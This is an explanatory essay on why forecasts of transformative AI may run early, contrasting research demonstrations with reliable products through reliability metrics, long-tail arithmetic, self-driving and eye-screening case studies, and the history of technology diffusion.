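# From AI research results to reliable products: how engineering difficulty bears on forecasts of rapid AI progress

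## What separates a demonstration from a product, and why forecasters argue about it

Many AI forecasts start from research results. A model passes a test that earlier models failed, and forecasters extend the trend to a date when AI will transform the economy. Engineers who have built robots, self-driving cars and other machine-learning products often object that these dates are too early. In their experience, getting a system to do something once is easy compared with getting it to do so dependably, which takes most of the time.

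Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, got a ride around Palo Alto from a friend who worked at Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of a Google project. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy mistakenly thought the technology was very close. He told the story in October 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most human work). By then he rode in Waymo's cars all the time, but he still called self-driving "not even near done".

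His standard was demanding, since driverless cars would have to be so common that people no longer bothered to get a licence. Someone who would settle for a paid ride with nobody at the wheel could answer that their standard has already been met, at least in some cities. So part of the disagreement is over which event counts as the arrival of a technology. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks blames many bad predictions on people who switch between such events without noticing.

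### One robot, followed from the lab to the economy

Suppose a laboratory builds a robot that folds towels. (The robot and all its numbers are invented.) After a morning of failed attempts, the lab films it folding one white bath towel on an empty table. The film is a **demonstration**, which shows that a system can do a task at least once, usually under conditions its makers chose. It proves that this hardware and software can fold a towel, which nobody knew before. But viewers can't tell from it how many takes the lab needed. Some people use the word more strictly. Brooks reserves "solid demonstration" for one "that works again and again", which requires much more than one filmed success.

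Next the lab tests the robot on a hundred different towels, and it folds 90. A fixed set of test tasks like this is a benchmark, and the score measures **capability**, meaning what a system can do at its best or on average.

**Reliability** is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds across repeated tries and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. Two towel-folding robots that both score 90% can differ in reliability. Robot A folds the same 90 towels every time and always fails on the ten dark ones, while Robot B has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any towel. A laundry could use Robot A by sorting out the dark towels first, but with Robot B, somebody would have to check every fold.

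Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task many times, compute (2*p* − 1)² from the task's success rate *p*, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the outcome never varies and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Robots A and B had the same benchmark score, but on this measure A scores 1 because its *p* is either 1 or 0 on every towel, while B scores 0.64 because its *p* is 0.9 on every towel.

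They call this property consistency, and it is one of four that they draw from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Robustness compares success under changed conditions with success under the usual ones. If the robot folds 90 towels in the lab and 63 under the laundry's yellow lights, its robustness is 0.7.
- Predictability concerns whether the system's stated confidence matches its results, so that people know when to step in.
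- Safety combines how often the system breaks a rule with how much harm follows. They keep it out of the overall average, because a machine that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still average nicely.

Rabanser and colleagues treat all four as independent of capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the four and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the world or retain a memory. A towel robot that can't pick up what it drops would presumably do badly on recoverability.

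A **product** is a system that people who did not build it can depend on, at a cost that makes it worth using. No fixed success rate makes a system a product, because the rate it needs depends on how much work each failure causes. Suppose a hotel laundry handles 5,000 towels a day and a worker folds one in 12 seconds, which comes to 1,000 minutes of work. A robot with 90% success leaves 500 failures. If a worker needs two minutes to notice each one, clear the machine and refold the towel, the failures also take 1,000 minutes, so the robot saves no labour. At 99% success they take 100 minutes, and at 99.9% they take ten. Engineers call each tenfold cut in the failure rate a nine. If each failure took the worker two seconds instead of two minutes, the 90% robot would already be a good buy.

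**Deployment** means putting a system to work in its real setting, with whatever human support it needs. A system can be deployed before it is a product. The lab could install its 90% robot in a laundry next week and pay someone to stand beside it, or have staff in another building take over the gripper when a towel snags. Seeing the robot at work in a real laundry therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is a product.

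The last stage is **diffusion**, the spread of a working product through firms and households. Other laundries wait until their current machines wear out before buying the robot. Insurers decide what they will cover, and managers rearrange the work around the robot. Wages and prices in the laundry trade shift only after much of this has happened.

Other writers divide the sequence differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the RAND research institute, separates three events: a capability first exists, people build it into widely used products or workflows, and it begins to have measurable effects on society. It has no separate step for making the capability dependable, which is the step engineers complain about most. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan includes that step in *AI as Normal Technology*.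 He puts products between methods and early adoption (a language model is a method, a code editor built on it is a product), and he warns of a "big gap between models and products".

### How forecasters arrive at a date

The disputed forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters define this more concretely as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In the towel story, that change comes at the end, after diffusion, but the usual forecasting methods mostly estimate dates for events near the beginning.

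One forecasting method extends a trend in benchmark results. The main example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which are systems that use tools or software to carry out tasks with many steps. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first estimate how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

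One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. If that pace holds, the trend reaches tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. An agent with a horizon of one hour would need a little over seven doublings to reach 167 hours, which would take about four years. If the faster growth of recent years continues, the date will be earlier.

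That date marks when an agent should be able to succeed about half the time on self-contained tasks with clear, automatic scoring. The same author warns against reading it as the date when people can hand such tasks over, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but no 99% horizon. The author estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at every length, almost none of them faulty.

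Another method extrapolates the growth of computing power. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, the most influential of this kind, starts from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs and projects when AI developers will have a comparable amount. Her median estimate was around 2050. Analysts who put newer trends into such models get central estimates nearer 2030. Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by assuming that AI systems will do a growing share of AI research, which speeds up further progress. These models assume that enough computing power will produce the capability. The simpler ones again forecast when someone could build the system, without adding time to make it dependable.

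Forecasters can also ask people for their estimates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. For the "full automation of labor" the median was 2116. The 69-year gap is a poor measure of the delay between ability and use if it comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues list the gap as an example of how much a question's wording can change the answers, but they also come close to treating it as the experts' estimate of that delay, since they describe the later milestone as one that requires economic deployment.

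Forecasting websites such as Metaculus pool predictions from many users. In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was about 2033. These websites need a definite test to settle each question, and that test tends to be narrower and easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that most of these methods forecast when a capability will appear, and that few directly address deployment or social change. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

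### The engineering argument

The engineers' objection applies when a forecaster treats the date for a capability as the date for transformation. Their argument has three premises.

**Premise 1:** Dependable products come long after demonstrations.

**Premise 2:** The causes of this delay are general, so it will recur in other fields.

**Premise 3:** The large effects that forecasters predict need dependable products.

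**Conclusion:** Dates for those effects that forecasters read off research results are too early.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it applies to fewer forecasts than it may seem to. It doesn't count against a forecaster who predicts only that some laboratory will have a certain system in 2030, or one who has already added enough years for engineering and adoption. The argument also doesn't estimate how long the delay will be. A delay of two years and a delay of thirty would both make a date "too early", but a government would prepare for them quite differently.

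Brooks accepts the whole argument and expects diffusion to add decades. Karpathy accepts most of it, and thinks the gap between demonstration and product is very large for some kinds of tasks, especially those where failures have severe consequences. He counts serious software engineering among them. Narayanan accepts the argument with a condition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread at the pace of earlier general technologies, and in his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defends that framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

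Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 for cars, but forecasters who expect rapid diffusion deny that it holds for software, because a company can send software to every customer over the internet as soon as it works. The test for software is how soon people have been able to rely on language models and the agents built on them.

Premise 2 is more disputed, and I suspect the argument depends mostly on it, since a long delay in one field proves little about the next unless the causes carry over. Patel raised two such objections with Karpathy. He said that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy doubted that the models have as much of these abilities as people suppose, but he accepted the point about cost and agreed that software is vastly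 easier to change than anything physical. Some forecasters go further and expect sufficiently capable systems to remove the obstacles to their own deployment. The histories of self-driving cars and of robots that learn from data bear on this premise, as does the question of whether agents become reliable as quickly as they become capable.

The forecasters with the shortest timelines disagree with the engineers mostly about premise 3. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems take over AI research inside the companies that build them. Such a system would not have to be a product in the sense above, because its users would be its makers, who know its faults and can check its work. If this speeds up AI research enough, very large gains in capability could come before outside customers have anything they can depend on. Whether that can happen depends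 on how much unreliability AI research can tolerate, and the best evidence on that is the laboratories' own use of AI.

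## The engineers' case: most of the work comes after the system first succeeds

Karpathy made the best-known statement of the engineers' case on Patel's podcast, where he called the road from demo to product a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and in his experience each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, and he was sure that more remained.

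At that pace one nine takes 20 to 30 months, and getting from 90% to 99.999% takes roughly seven to ten years. Karpathy didn't say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else, and the number of nines a car has depends on the unit. A car that needs help once in a hundred miles succeeds on 99% of miles but on only about 90% of ten-mile trips. The choice of unit has little effect on his estimate, because cutting failures per mile tenfold also cuts failures per trip almost tenfold. More importantly, the same amount of work may take fewer months if a company hires more engineers or if AI takes over part of the engineering.

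In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, describes the same pattern at his company. He says the latest technology of the day makes it fairly easy to get started, and the really hard problems are in the "remaining 0.0001%". A team can take one large model that turns sensor data into a path for the car, combine it with a model that understands images and text, add a simulator, and almost at once have a great demo and perhaps even a driver-assistance system. Removing the driver takes far more work, some of which looks trivial from outside. David George, the investor interviewing him, gives the example of letting a passenger out on a busy street, where the car may be blocking a driveway just as the garage door opens. Dolgov has a commercial reason to stress how hard the late work is, since his company has done so much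 of it, but he also has more experience of it than almost anyone.

Karpathy extends his claim to software that other people depend on. He exempts "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program to a model and uses the result with little checking, because mistakes there do little harm. A mistake in production code can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that even if a coding agent made a catastrophic mistake only once in seven years' worth of work, which he gave as the accident rate for human drivers, the mistakes would come much more often than every seven years because the agent writes code constantly. But programmers, unlike drivers, can test a change before they release it and withdraw it afterwards, so the number of nines a coding agent needs depends on how good the checks around it are. By early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming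 is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, Karpathy himself was calling such agents reliable.

Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers in 2022. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist makes a related argument and puts general AI at least 50 years away. The researcher says that every small advance takes great effort, that many steps remain, and that a failure at any of them could limit what present methods can do. The researcher adds that AI tools break down in obvious places once people push them beyond "the box that they're currently used in".

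This argument is about research, where it is weaker than in engineering. A research step has to succeed only once, in one laboratory, and people can look for a way around a step that fails, whereas a product has to complete every step on every run. Language models have also overcome several of their 2022 limitations, although their makers still understand little of how they work.

### What a demonstration leaves out

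Karpathy says demos leave him "extremely unimpressed". He trusts a demo slightly more if he can interact with it than if somebody prepared it to show him, but he still wants to see the product.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If the towel robot fails nine times in ten and the lab films 20 attempts, the lab has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean fold, and the public sees only that one. Even if the lab filmed one attempt and released it whatever the result, the public would learn little about the robot's reliability from so small a sample.

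Malhar Patel works at Applied Intuition, which helps other firms bring autonomous vehicles to market. In 8VC's *Boris Sofman (Bedrock Robotics) & Malhar Patel (Applied Intuition) Fireside Chat*, he says that basically every university can show an autonomous system running in some small way, but that the companies that last are those whose systems work in production, at scale and for long periods. Peter Ludwig, one of Applied Intuition's founders, told the podcast Latent Space that after nearly a decade, he and his co-founder can look at a robotics demo and predict the next 20 problems its makers will hit.

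If Ludwig is right, one robotics company after another runs into the same problems, which gives some support to premise 2 of the engineering argument, that the causes of delay are general. But this also suggests that the delay could shrink, because a newcomer can plan for problems that somebody else can list in advance, or pay a company like Applied Intuition to solve them.

### Errors compound over steps

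A system that usually gets each step right can still fail at most of its jobs. VentureBeat applies this point to the agents that businesses use. In a typical job, an agent might work out what the user wants, fetch background information, make a plan, call several tools, check the result, format it and log what happened. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

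An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete 36% of 20-step jobs. At 99% per step it will complete 82%, and at 99.9% it will complete 98%. To complete 99% of these jobs, it would need 99.95% success at every step. When failures are rare, a job's failure rate is about the failure rate per step times the number of steps, so a job with ten times as many steps needs one more nine at each step (99.9% instead of 99%, for example) to be equally dependable.

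The formula assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If they cluster in the same jobs, the agent finishes many more jobs. Suppose 5% of jobs involve a file format the agent can't read, and it fails at every step of those jobs but at no step of the others. It still fails at 5% of steps, but it finishes 95% of jobs instead of 36%.

The formula also assumes that the agent can't recover from a failure. Suppose the agent with 95% success per step notices four out of five of its failures and gets one more try at each of those steps. A step then ends in failure only 1.2% of the time, and the 20-step job succeeds 79% of the time, even though the agent is no better at the steps themselves. This is one reason to expect fewer compounding errors in programming, where an agent can run a test and try again, than in work where a mistake is hard to undo, such as a robot dropping a glass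 or an agent emailing the wrong customer.

### The long tail

Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Weights & Biases in 2021 that the world varies so much that "there's always something new", both in driving and in handling objects. Engineers use the term "long tail" for situations that are each rare but together make up a large share of those a deployed system encounters. How much trouble the tail causes depends on how quickly frequency falls from common situations to rare ones, as a simple model shows.

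In a simple model, the *k*-th most common kind of situation turns up with a probability proportional to *k*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. If *a* = 2, the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first. The system in this model fails at every kind it has never met, and engineers permanently fix its handling of each kind as soon as that kind turns up. The failure rate after *N* trials is then the probability that the next trial brings a new kind.

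1. A kind with probability *q* turns up about *Nq* times in *N* trials. So the system has probably met the kinds whose probability is above 1/*N*, and probably not the others.
2. Since the probabilities fall as *k*^(−*a*), they reach 1/*N* at about the *K*-th kind, where *K* is proportional to *N*^(1/*a*).
3. Adding up the probabilities of all the kinds beyond *K* gives a total proportional to *K*^(−(*a*−1)). Putting in the value of *K*, the failure rate shrinks as *N*^(−(1−1/*a*)).

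For *a* = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so a tenfold cut in failures takes 100 times as much experience. It takes about 32 times as much for *a* = 3 and 1,000 times as much for *a* = 1.5. With a thin tail, such as one where each kind is half as common as the one before, it takes about ten times as much. The table gives approximate totals.

| Failure rate | Trials, long tail (*a* = 2) | Kinds met and fixed | Trials, thin tail (halving) | Kinds met and fixed |
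|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| 1% | 4,800 | 95 | 140 | 7 or 8 |
| 0.1% | 480,000 | 950 | 1,400 | 11 |

Whether every nine takes the "same amount of work", as Karpathy says, depends on what the work is. If it consists of fixing one kind of situation after another, he is right about the thin tail, where each nine takes three or four more fixes. He is too optimistic about the long tail in the table, where each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before.

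If the work consists mainly of gathering experience, each nine takes ten times as many trials even with the thin tail. The effort per nine can stay constant only if the team's supply of experience grows fast enough. With *a* = 2, a company that could multiply its total number of trials by 100 every two years would gain a nine every two years. But if there are finitely many kinds of situation and none is much rarer than the rest, each nine takes a constant number of additional trials, about 230 for 100 equally common kinds. A machine in a closed factory cell might come close to meeting this condition, unlike a car in a city.

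Simulation is one way to give a system more experience than it gets on the road. Dolgov says that Waymo can turn one event from the road into thousands or tens of thousands of variations, and that it also builds scenes that are not based on anything its cars have encountered. He says that having the right data matters as well as the number of miles, because models have to learn from rare cases. The table's figures are for a team that waits for rare cases to turn up, so a team that looks for them can do better.

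The model's weak point is the value of *a*, which I set to 2 to make the arithmetic easy. A forecaster applying the model to driving or housework would have to estimate it from data. The model also treats all failures as equally bad. In practice, a system that recognises an unfamiliar situation can often stop and ask a person for help. Rare situations then take up staff time instead of causing accidents, and the company can deploy the system long before it has encountered all of them. Karpathy suspects that Waymo's remote staff give more of this help than riders realise.

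### How many trials it takes to show that a system is dependable

Even when a system has reached a given nine, its makers have to test whether it has. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the makers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

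It takes 300 trials without a failure to establish a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 to establish one below 0.1%. Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials to confirm, however much work it takes to achieve. Patel estimated that human drivers make about one mistake per 400,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car makes mistakes no more often than that, its makers would need 1.2 million miles without a mistake, or 1.9 million miles with only one.

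Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers change the software. Few companies could afford to repeat the driving on real roads each time, and Dolgov says Waymo has to evaluate each new version in simulation. By August 2024 its cars had driven more than 15 million miles without a driver and tens of billions of miles in simulation. The simulated miles count as evidence only if the simulator is realistic. Dolgov requires realistic sensor data and behaviour from pedestrians and other drivers, and he also wants to know how often each simulated scene occurs in the real world. That frequency matters because the rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet, so a million miles without a failure on an empty motorway would be weak evidence of how safely a car drives in a city.

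Software agents have an advantage here, because a company can run one through 3,000 tasks overnight and pay only for the computing. The company still has to make sure that the tasks resemble what customers will ask for and that a person or a program can judge the results correctly.

### The rest of the system

The model is often a small part of a working product. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the other parts in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is a programmers' term for the later work that a shortcut creates. Drawing on their own experience, they estimated that a mature machine-learning system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which carries data into and out of general-purpose software packages.

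They summed up one of the main difficulties as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one also changes the effect of the others. If the towel team retrains its robot on dark towels, the robot may start folding white ones differently, perhaps worse. This breaks the assumption in the table above that a fix lasts.

Some problems come from outside the model. If another team corrects a fault in a data source, the change can harm a model that had learned to compensate for the fault. Engineers may also leave old experimental code in place because removing it takes effort. Sculley and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because such code started running.

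In 2015 a team usually trained its own model for each task. Today many teams rent a general model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and a paragraph of instructions can replace months of data collection and training. Coding agents also write much of the glue code. But teams that rent a model depend more on their supplier. When the supplier replaces the model, instructions that worked with the old one may stop working, and the team has to test its whole product again.

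### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied one model's use in Thai clinics. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 1,500 eye doctors. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to a specialist, and the results could take ten weeks. Google's model could assess a picture within minutes. In earlier tests it had scored above 90% on both sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it caught) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes it cleared).

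Between November 2018 and August 2019, the researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. In the first six months of use, the nurses put 1,838 pictures through the system, and it rejected 393 (21%) as too poor to read. Lighting was a large part of the problem. Retinal photography works best in a dark room, where the pupils widen, and only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken.

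The developers had set a high standard for picture quality so that the model wouldn't guess. But under the rules of the study, a patient with an unreadable picture had to see an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses sometimes thought a rejected picture plainly showed a healthy eye, and they spent time trying to take a better one. At some clinics, nurses discouraged patients from taking part for fear of causing them needless hardship.

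Poor internet connections caused further delays. Each picture had to go to a distant server, and at some clinics the upload took 60 to 90 seconds while patients waited. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

The model did not misread an eye in any of these episodes. But if it was right about 95% of the pictures it accepted, only about 75% of all the pictures got a correct reading. The benchmark score did not reflect this because it was measured on pictures that were good enough to read.

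The researchers then changed the rules so that a specialist looked at unreadable pictures and the patient's records before the patient was sent to hospital. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published results for 7,940 patients at nine Thai clinics in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The system caught 91% of the sight-threatening cases, while specialists who read the same pictures caught 85%. By 2024, Google reported that the model had supported about 600,000 screenings. The obstacles could be overcome, but the results from the Thai clinics came six years after Google's researchers first published the model's laboratory results in 2016.

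### Can a more general model fix many rare cases at once?

The long-tail calculation assumes that engineers fix situations one at a time and that the system fails at everything new. Patel's objection about common sense applies here, because a general model might do better on both counts. His example was a person at the roadside waving a car on, which such a model might understand without specific training. If so, deploying AI in a new field would be more like taking a driverless car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

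Karpathy has doubts about today's models, but he conceded that a special-purpose system such as a self-driving car may be harder to build in one respect, because it isn't a by-product of something more general that people are already building at scale.

The table helps to show how much a general model could gain. Suppose it handles 90% of the situations that are new to both it and its engineers, regardless of how rare they are. The failure rate is then ten times lower after any number of trials. That adds a nine, which with *a* = 2 would otherwise take 100 times the experience. The next nine still takes 100 times the experience unless the model improves. A successor that handles 99% of unfamiliar situations would immediately add another nine to every product built on the model.

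So the objection is strongest if each new generation of general models keeps cutting failures in unfamiliar situations by a large factor. The constant work Karpathy describes would still be needed, but a few AI companies would do most of it for everyone else.

Dolgov's account offers evidence for both sides. He says that bigger models do generalise better, and that Waymo got a huge boost from the image-recognition networks of about 2012, from the transformer (the design behind today's language models) after 2017, and more recently from models that combine images and language. But he says none of these was enough. This is partly because a car's model has to run on a computer inside the vehicle, so Waymo trains a very large model and uses it to teach a smaller one. An agent that runs in a data centre can use a larger model, so the experience with cars may understate what general models can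 do for office work.

His remarks date from 2024 and Karpathy's from 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since. Only repeated trials under changed conditions can show whether they have improved as much on unfamiliar situations as on benchmarks. Better generalisation would also have solved only some of the problems in Thailand. A better model might have read some of the darker pictures, but the clinic that lost its internet connection would still have had to send patients home.

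## The case that adoption sets the pace

Some writers expect the work of adopting AI, more than engineering, to determine how soon it changes the economy. Even if Google had fixed every fault that its eye-screening system showed in Thailand, clinics would still have had to pay for the system and train their nurses, and officials would have had to decide who is responsible for a missed case.

The main statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

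### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: invention (of methods), innovation (which turns methods into products), adoption and diffusion. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, and it may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Most writers would use "diffusion" for both of the last two stages.

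A different constraint limits the speed of each stage. Anyone can open a chatbot today, but it takes time to learn where it helps and where it makes mistakes. Organisations have a harder problem, because much of what their staff know isn't written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, may need its own trial and error. Changing laws and professional rules requires many people to agree. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

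Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators demand more there. Their evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these use simple statistical models of a kind that is decades old, and none use transformers. They attribute this largely to safety, because testers find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave. But complex models may also predict such things little better than simple ones, in which case the agencies haven't been slow to adopt anything useful.

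Another of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, from the hospital-records company Epic, did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from its treatment.

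This case illustrates the engineers' complaint well but is a poor example of slow adoption. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when Andrew Wong and colleagues published their evaluation in 2021, so if anything, hospitals had adopted it too quickly.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised in 2026

Narayanan conceded in a 2026 interview that he expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely enough (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI Links, 7/18/2026*). People would keep the work that nobody has specified, including deciding what to do next.

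In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan accepts that AGI is already here in one sense, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy without further improvement once people have dealt with the obstacles to using them. He expects that to take a couple of decades and says that firms and institutions have barely begun. He also notes that reliability is the concern people raise most often about agents, which brings his view closer to that of the engineers.

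In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study these obstacles. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capabilities will.

So their view of capabilities has changed a lot, while their estimate of the delay has hardly changed. This is consistent, because the estimate never depended on AI being weak. For the same reason, a new model's test results can't count against their view, however good they are, but a rapid rise in how much people use AI and in what they produce with it could.

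### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks published his own account in August 2026, with rough figures for each step:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| From obscurity to hype | Sometimes months |
| From a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of use at scale |

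His example of hype is the advertising on San Francisco's buses. In mid-2025 he saw no advertisements for AI agents, and about a year later nearly all the AI advertisements he saw were for agents.

His software example is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began developing it in 1969, and companies were selling versions 15 years later, but Microsoft's Windows became the dominant system. Linux, a free version of Unix, dates from 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Today Linux runs billions of mobile devices and most of the computers behind websites.

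The 21 years from 1991 to 2012 fit Brooks's figure, but Microsoft sold the main rival to Linux, so it had more reason than almost anyone to adopt it late. Google was running its search engine on Linux in 1998, and by the end of 2004 more than half of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used it. Android, a phone system built on Linux, went on sale in 2008 and had a billion users by 2014. Linux spread within 7 to 13 years where buyers were choosing new machines anyway. It still hasn't displaced Windows on office computers, where switching would mean giving up familiar programs. The example therefore supports a claim about replacing entrenched software better than it supports a general figure of 20 years.

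Brooks gives another software example in a *Newsweek* profile, *The Myth Buster*. The internet was running out of addresses, and engineers planned to move it to a new address system, IPv6, between 2001 and 2003. In 2024, more than half of all traffic still used the old system. The change was unusually hard because a network gains little from switching until others do too. By contrast, a firm that wants an AI agent to handle its invoices doesn't have to wait for its competitors to adopt one.

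A reader suggested to Brooks that these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake", but the reader was describing a trend, and there is evidence for one. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies from the past two centuries. Countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, but adopted newer technologies sooner. Figures based on sailing ships and electric light are therefore probably too high for AI, though the trend doesn't show by how much.

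### Why electricity did so little for factories at first

In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. In *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo (electric generator), which had also disappointed people for decades. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, gives some of his figures. At the turn of the century, about two decades after the light bulb was invented in 1879, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

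In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how manufacturers replaced this arrangement with separate electric motors between 1880 and 1930. At first they often just added motors to their existing equipment. Each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines, so the building and the flow of work stayed much the same.

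The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe what this made possible:

- Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts, so materials moved through the factory faster and with less backtracking.
- Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, which cost less to build.
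- Engineers could change one department without shutting down the whole plant.

To get the full benefits of electric power, a firm usually needed a new factory, and replacing an old one that still worked didn't pay. Many firms waited until the investment boom of the 1920s to build. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, or over 60% in total. It had grown by less than 1% a year, or under 35% in total, over about the previous three decades.

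This history supports the claim that firms have to reorganise before a new technology pays off. But it is weaker evidence for how long people take to adopt a finished product, because electricity was too expensive for much of the period. David and Wright say that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when power companies' rates fell substantially. If a product has to be worth its cost, electric power wasn't yet a product for many factories in 1900. Higher wages also gave firms more reason to use labour efficiently. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier.

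The 1920s also show that a slow start can end in a sudden rise. An observer in 1919 who extended the trend of the previous thirty years would have badly underestimated the next ten. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

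An office that adopts AI has less to rebuild than a steam-powered factory did when it switched to electricity, since the office already has computers and an internet connection. But it would still have to decide who checks the AI's work and which jobs to combine or drop.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The question originally covered only use "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "in any business function", which also covers simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Federal Reserve (2026) put the share at about 18% at the end of 2025, but most of the increase came from the new wording.

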